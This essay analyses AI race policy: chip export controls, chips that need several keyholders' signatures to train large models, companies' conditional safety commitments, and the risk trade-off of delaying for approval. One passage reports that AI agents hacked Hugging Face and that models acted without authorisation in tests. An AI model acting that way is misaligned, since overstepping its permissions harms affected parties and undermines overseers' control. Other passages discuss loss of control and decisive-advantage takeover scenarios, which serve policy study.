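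Controls help more if the leader slows down instead of stopping, because the leader can then stay ahead by matching the speed of the follower's own research. Suppose a follower normally keeps pace with the leader entirely through its own research. If controls halved its compute, it would slow to 71% of its former speed, and a leader that slowed to 80% would pull further ahead. With its full compute, the same follower would overtake that leader after 35 months under the earlier assumptions.

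A leader with a four-month development cycle could stop all work for about seven weeks after each model, which would slow it to 71% of its normal speed, and still keep its lead. This result doesn't depend on diffusion, but it requires the controls to keep the follower's compute at half of what it would otherwise be.

### Chips that need several signatures

Export controls limit who may own a chip, but a government could also restrict how the owner uses it. Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control of risky training runs as one possible way to enforce AI rules through compute.

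Such a system could use digital signatures. Each keyholder would have a secret key, and each chip would store the matching public keys. Before a large training run, the developer would request a licence that named the chips, the maximum amount of computing and an expiry date. Keyholders who agreed would sign it. A security processor on each chip would check the signatures, allow the run if at least k of the n keyholders had provided valid ones, and count the computing used. Each licence would carry a unique number so that the developer couldn't use it twice.

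The chips would also have to detect a large training run. Otherwise, a developer could divide the work among 10,000 chips and make each part look like a small job. One way to prevent this is to limit how fast unlicensed chips can exchange data outside a small group, since large runs need fast connections between many chips.

James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more general system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would check whether people's use of the AI chip followed a set of rules. The parties could change the rules if at least k of the n parties voted to do so, and some parties could have vetoes. If they couldn't agree, the chips would continue to allow a baseline set of uses.

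The baseline limits what a keyholder can gain by refusing consent. It might cover small research jobs and running models that the keyholders have already approved. A hospital could then keep using its AI system while governments argued about a new training run, and the developer would still have revenue. But the parties would have to agree on the baseline in advance, and a generous one could eventually allow dangerous work.

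Vetoes can greatly increase the chance of deadlock. If five keyholders each independently approve a change with probability 0.9, the change passes 99% of the time under a 3-of-5 rule, but only 81% of the time if two of the five also have vetoes. In a treaty between the United States and China, both governments would probably insist on a veto anyway.

Licences that expire quickly make a run easier to stop, but they also make unwanted interruptions more likely. Suppose three keyholders must all renew a licence every 30 days, and each independently agrees 90% of the time. A 90-day run would need an initial licence and two renewals, and would have only a 39% chance of getting all of them. A licence for the whole run would avoid this, but stopping the run in an emergency would then require a separate mechanism.

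Programmable chips could also reduce approval delay. The keyholders might agree that any run below a certain size could start immediately if the developer used approved safety tests. The chips would check what they could, and people would review only the exceptions. However, a chip can measure a run's size much more easily than it can detect deception in a model.

The technology for enforcing multi-party approval on chips is not ready. Sastry and colleagues note that some compute policies are already in trials, but others still need fundamental research. Checking a signature is an old and reliable technique, but keeping the check secure for years is much harder when a government with a good laboratory has the chip. Even location tracking, which is far simpler than multi-party approval, is controversial. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new,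 untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall, though the association also has a financial interest because its members would have to pay for them.

Chips already in use pose another problem. If total compute doubled every six months and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would provide only a sixteenth of the total after two years. But their owners could still use them to train any model they can train today.

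A rival must also choose to buy the restricted chips. Beijing has kept out H200s, which need no foreign signature to run, so it would probably be even less willing to accept chips that need one. China might accept them as part of a treaty if American developers had to use the same mechanism and Chinese engineers could inspect its design. Without a treaty, multi-signature chips are more useful for enforcing a rule among developers who have accepted it than for restraining a developer who hasn't.

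### When controls backfire

Opponents argue that the controls speed up the development of substitutes. Townhall's columnist, a former congressman, voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export purposes, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He fears that chip buyers will also avoid American products.

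Evidence from the Chinese market only partly supports his argument. Huawei's shipments grew quickly while American restrictions were in force, but Beijing also kept H200s out after Washington had agreed to their sale. Chinese leaders evidently want a domestic industry whether or not American chips are available. Earlier controls may have strengthened that wish, and if so, allowing sales now would not necessarily undo the effect.

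Controls would help an American pause in the early years but harm a later one if they caused a shortage at first and eventually led China to build twice as much computing power as it would otherwise have had. In the formula, halving China's compute adds about two months to its catch-up time, and doubling it removes about two. Controls on chipmaking equipment would make that doubling less likely.

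Controls can also make a common rule harder to negotiate. The week the rental rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could again restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need, when its suspension of an earlier ban expired. But according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Xi Jinping and Trump met days after the rule appeared, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. The talks continued despite the dispute, but neither government agreed to any limit on development. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still thought the new controls threatened the fragile détente.

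A government could offer to relax chip controls in return for a verified limit on training. This would give China a reason to negotiate only if it wanted the chips, and in 2026 it was rejecting many of them. The chips would also shorten the time available to respond if China later broke the agreement. In Gan's treaty example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 if compute doubles every six months, but only until month 10.9 if it doubles every three months. A deal might therefore offer China access to existing computing services in return for limits on training, instead of allowing it to build up a large stock of new chips.

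Controls also become less effective as developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, a developer with half as much compute as a rival will reach that level 7.6 months later, assuming its compute does not grow. If its compute also doubles every six months, the delay is only 3.3 months. Chip controls can therefore delay a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

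Better algorithms do less to weaken controls as a way to keep a lead, because American developers can use them too. They matter more for thresholds that governments write into law. If algorithms keep improving at that rate, the 750 chips now exempt under the rental rule will do the work of 2,250 of today's chips after one year and 6,750 after two. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the controlled technologies periodically, partly for this reason. To keep the rental rule equally strict, BIS would have to lower its threshold by two-thirds every year, which would affect more and more small businesses and universities.

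## Whether falling behind is worse than going faster

Chip controls can slow a rival but not stop it, so a developer that waits for approval may still lose ground. That is a good reason to reject an approval requirement only if losing ground does more harm than the requirement prevents. Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of Defense, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026). Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not reliably do what people intend.

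### The case for a careful leader

The best argument for staying in front is about safety. Suppose several developers can build very powerful AI, but only some of them are careful. If a careful one holds back, someone more reckless builds it anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. If that is right, it matters a great deal who those people are.

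A careful leader might also make its rivals safer, by studying dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable models and by setting an example. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

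The last part of the argument concerns power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects whoever has superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) to have "complete dominance over those who don't". Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites both men as advocates of getting there first.

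Only the argument about power requires a developer to be first. Anthropic published its original safety policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Thezvi also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Safety research doesn't require first place either, because when the median lead lasts about seven weeks, a company just behind the leader can study models that are nearly as capable. A company two years behind could not. Research and example-setting are therefore reasons to stay near the front, which a developer can do despite short delays.

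### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's safety policy shows how the fear of falling behind can change a company's commitments. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing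 ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition when it announced the new version. It said that it had in some cases been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. For example, the think tank RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

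The new policy contains promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer has a significant lead |
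| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is the case that worries people most. The promise to delay while in the lead may seldom apply, since the leader in AI has changed so often. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is in the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the company's argument about competitors.

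Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic in the comments replied that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, and called the change "massive". In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause when the policy did not require a pause. It used that freedom in November to hold back the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

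OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar escape clauses in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

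Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, but together they could let one careless release lower standards across the industry. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 23%, and it would fall only to about 19% if one developer stopped. Each could truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, even though the five together create all of the risk.

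Anthropic partly guards against abuse of this reasoning by requiring more approvals when it argues that stopping alone would do little good. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its published risk assessments. If a decision to go ahead rests heavily on a comparison with competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the assessment. But all of these approvers are part of Anthropic's own governance, and outside reviewers can publish criticism but can't block anything.

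### Comparing the two risks

Suppose a developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built the decisive AI system first, and its rival would have a 20% chance. If the rival has a 30% chance of building it first, the total risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%.

Approval cuts the risk from the developer's own system to 6%, but the delay raises the rival's chance of arriving first to 50%. The total risk is then 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 20% = 13%, the same as before.

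More generally, approval reduces the total risk if

(1 − q)c > g(R − r)

where q is the rival's chance of arriving first without the rule, g is how much the rule adds to that chance, c is the cut in the developer's own risk, r is its risk after the cut, and R is the rival's risk. The left side is the benefit of making the developer safer in the races it would have won without the rule. The right side is the extra danger in the races that the delay hands to the rival. In the example, both sides equal 2.8%.

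The result depends on how much more dangerous the rival is, which this table varies while keeping the other numbers the same. The last column shows how much the rival's chance of arriving first can rise without making the total risk higher than before.

| Rival's risk | Total without approval | Total with approval | Largest acceptable increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 70 points |
| 15% | 11.5% | 10.5% | 31 points |
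| 20% | 13% | 13% | 20 points |
| 30% | 16% | 18% | 12 points |
| 50% | 22% | 28% | 6 points |

If the rival is as safe as the developer was before the approval rule, the rule reduces total risk unless the rival becomes certain to arrive first, and even then the rule doesn't increase it. If the rival is five times as dangerous, a small increase in its chance of arriving first can outweigh the benefit.

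An increase of 20 points is large, since a 12-month delay in Gan's contest between three evenly matched developers raised the other two's combined chance of winning by only 16 points. A three-week delay would raise it by about one point. With rivals at 20% risk, that delay would be worth accepting if approval cut the developer's own risk from 10% to about 9.6%. If approval cut it to 6%, the delay could last about six months before the total risk rose, or a little under two months with rivals at 50% risk. These figures depend on Gan's guess about how much a head start helps, and a fiercer contest would shorten both limits.

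The calculation also assumes that only the first developer to finish poses a risk. If both finish, and each is as dangerous finishing second as finishing first, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% without the rule and 1 − 0.94 × 0.8 = about 25% with it. In that case, falling behind doesn't reduce safety. The argument for keeping a careful developer in the lead holds only if the winner prevents the loser from causing a catastrophe later, perhaps by using its AI to defend everyone or by forcing the loser to stop.

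Approval could also change how dangerous the rival is. If Anthropic is right that a careful developer's safety research suffers when the developer falls behind, the rival's risk might rise from 20% to 24%, which would bring the total risk with approval to 15%. But in the race Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a rival took more precautions when a rule held its competitor to full safety. If the rival's risk fell to 16%, the total would be 11%. Nobody has measured either effect.

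### When winning would be decisive

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and argue that they imply racing is dangerous. The racers assume that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. For the advantage to be decisive, that country's military power must grow too fast for others to keep up, and the new system must be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.

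A government that expected its rival to gain such a weapon would have good reason to attack the rival's project before it finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid an attack. The government might not understand what is coming, but that contradicts the racers' own assumption. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres. Or the government might believe it can win the race itself, but that requires a close race, in which the leader may lose.

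Katzke and Futerman also argue that the same features that make winning decisive make loss of control worse. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The rapid growth in ability that produces a decisive lead also leaves the least time to find and correct mistakes. Even if the builders keep control, whoever directs the system would have unprecedented power at home, which they think would probably be incompatible with liberal democracy.

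This is a strong argument that a race is dangerous, but it does not by itself show that one country should accept delay. If rapid growth tripled every risk in the invented example, the total would be 39% with or without approval. Approval could lower the total if rapid growth also made the careful developer's methods less effective, so that the two developers became almost equally dangerous. Suppose approval cut the developer's risk from 50% to 46%, and the rival's risk was 52%. With the same loss of ground as before, the total would fall slightly, from 50.6% to 49%. Such similar risks are more plausible the faster AI improves, because neither side would have much time to apply what it knew about safety.

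The effect of a smaller American lead on the risk of war is harder to judge. It might give China less reason to attack, since China could still hope to win the race. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that AI capability is hard to measure, so two countries could each enter a war expecting to win it. A close race could make that mistake more likely.

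Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Gan's inspection game was a prisoner's dilemma, because a country did better by advancing whether its rival advanced or paused. Which of the two applies depends on how dangerous it is to advance alone. Gan set that risk at 20%. If it were above 34% and the payoffs stayed the same, a country would prefer to pause when its rival paused.

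Advocates of racing can still reasonably reply that even in a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. Katzke and Futerman would use inspections to change that expectation. They think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would be distinct enough from ordinary AI work. Until such inspections exist, each government has to guess what the other will do. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could create the danger it was meant to avert. In the invented example, if rejecting the approval rule provoked the rival to speed up and raised its chance of arriving first from 30% to 40%, the total risk without the rule would be 14%, one percentage point higher than with it.

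### Leads that do not last

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief rests on the assumptions that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that the country ends up safer.

Abiri counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that abandoned its safeguards for such a lead would soon lose it and might never get the safeguards back.

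Advocates of racing can reply that a country can stay ahead even if each of its advances is soon copied. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, because American developers kept advancing while Chinese developers caught up with earlier American work. This reply is correct, but it also weakens the case against requiring approval. A lead that American developers keep renewing can survive an occasional delay of a few weeks, as long as the delays don't also slow the research that renews it.

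On the second assumption, Abiri cites research on environmental rules, including a review which found that they generally had small effects on competitiveness. But such rules don't usually require a company to get several parties' consent before selling each new product. The software surveys, which examined outside approval directly, found that it slowed releases. Abiri's evidence therefore weakens the claim that all regulation is ruinous more than the claim that shared approval takes time.

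Abiri's reply to the third assumption is the most relevant to comparing the two risks. Rivals and criminals who copy or steal a leader's model also get its dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons. A developer that races ahead with poor security therefore makes its rivals more dangerous as well as itself. Keyholders could reduce both dangers by insisting on better security before a model is trained.

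### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson question whether the competition is a race. The space race had a clear end when astronauts landed on the Moon. AI has no such end, they argue, because knowledge spreads and the loser can keep going. For example, DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first one, although OpenAI had not explained its method. Going faster can therefore speed up a competitor too.

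Arbel and Tokson think a country could win permanently only by disabling its rival, whether by conquering it, destroying its AI research or threatening it severely enough to make it submit. If officials mean this by winning, Arbel and Tokson want them to say so openly, since voters might judge it differently from an ordinary lead in technology.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced lithography for decades. These leads rest on factories, huge investment and practical skill, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm. America's lead in AI chips looks more like these than like the lead OpenAI got from its reasoning method, and a review before release would do little to reduce it.

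For those who favor racing, the most plausible finish line is AI that improves itself, because the first country to have it might pull further ahead every month. Arbel and Tokson reply that a widening lead would require exponential growth, while returns in technology usually diminish, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader.

Even exponential growth may not give the leading country a decisive advantage. Suppose both countries' AI doubles in power every four months and one country is seven months ahead. Its AI will stay about 3.4 times as powerful as its rival's however long the race goes on, and that ratio will grow only if each doubling comes faster than the last. A one-month stop would cut the ratio to about 2.8. Whether that matters depends on how large an advantage is decisive, which nobody knows. The month could matter a great deal if a threefold advantage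 is enough, but if tenfold is necessary, the leader would not have had it even without the stop.

Arbel and Tokson argue that deploying superintelligence before anyone can reliably align it would be reckless, whoever did it, though they do not deny that it could bring enormous strategic advantages. The decision therefore again depends on how much safer the leader is than its rival, and on whether a short delay would make the leader safer still.

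### Who counts as careful

Almost any developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose two developers each have a 10% risk, but each thinks the other's is 30%. Each expects that accepting an approval requirement would raise the total risk from 16% to 18%, so both refuse. In fact, the total would have fallen from 10% to 8% if one had accepted, and to 6% if both had, with neither losing ground to the other.

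Events in 2026 gave developers some reason to doubt that they are as careful as they think. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models also acted without authorisation during tests. Neither case shows that a rival would have done better, and a company that reports its failures can look worse than one that hides them. But both cases suggest that even the developers who sound most cautious pose dangers that outside approval could reduce.

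Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of how its competitors' abilities and safeguards compare with its own whenever it relies on that comparison. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A keyholder with access to several developers would be better placed to make the comparison and would have less to gain from a flattering answer, but it could not assess a foreign laboratory that refused to let it in.
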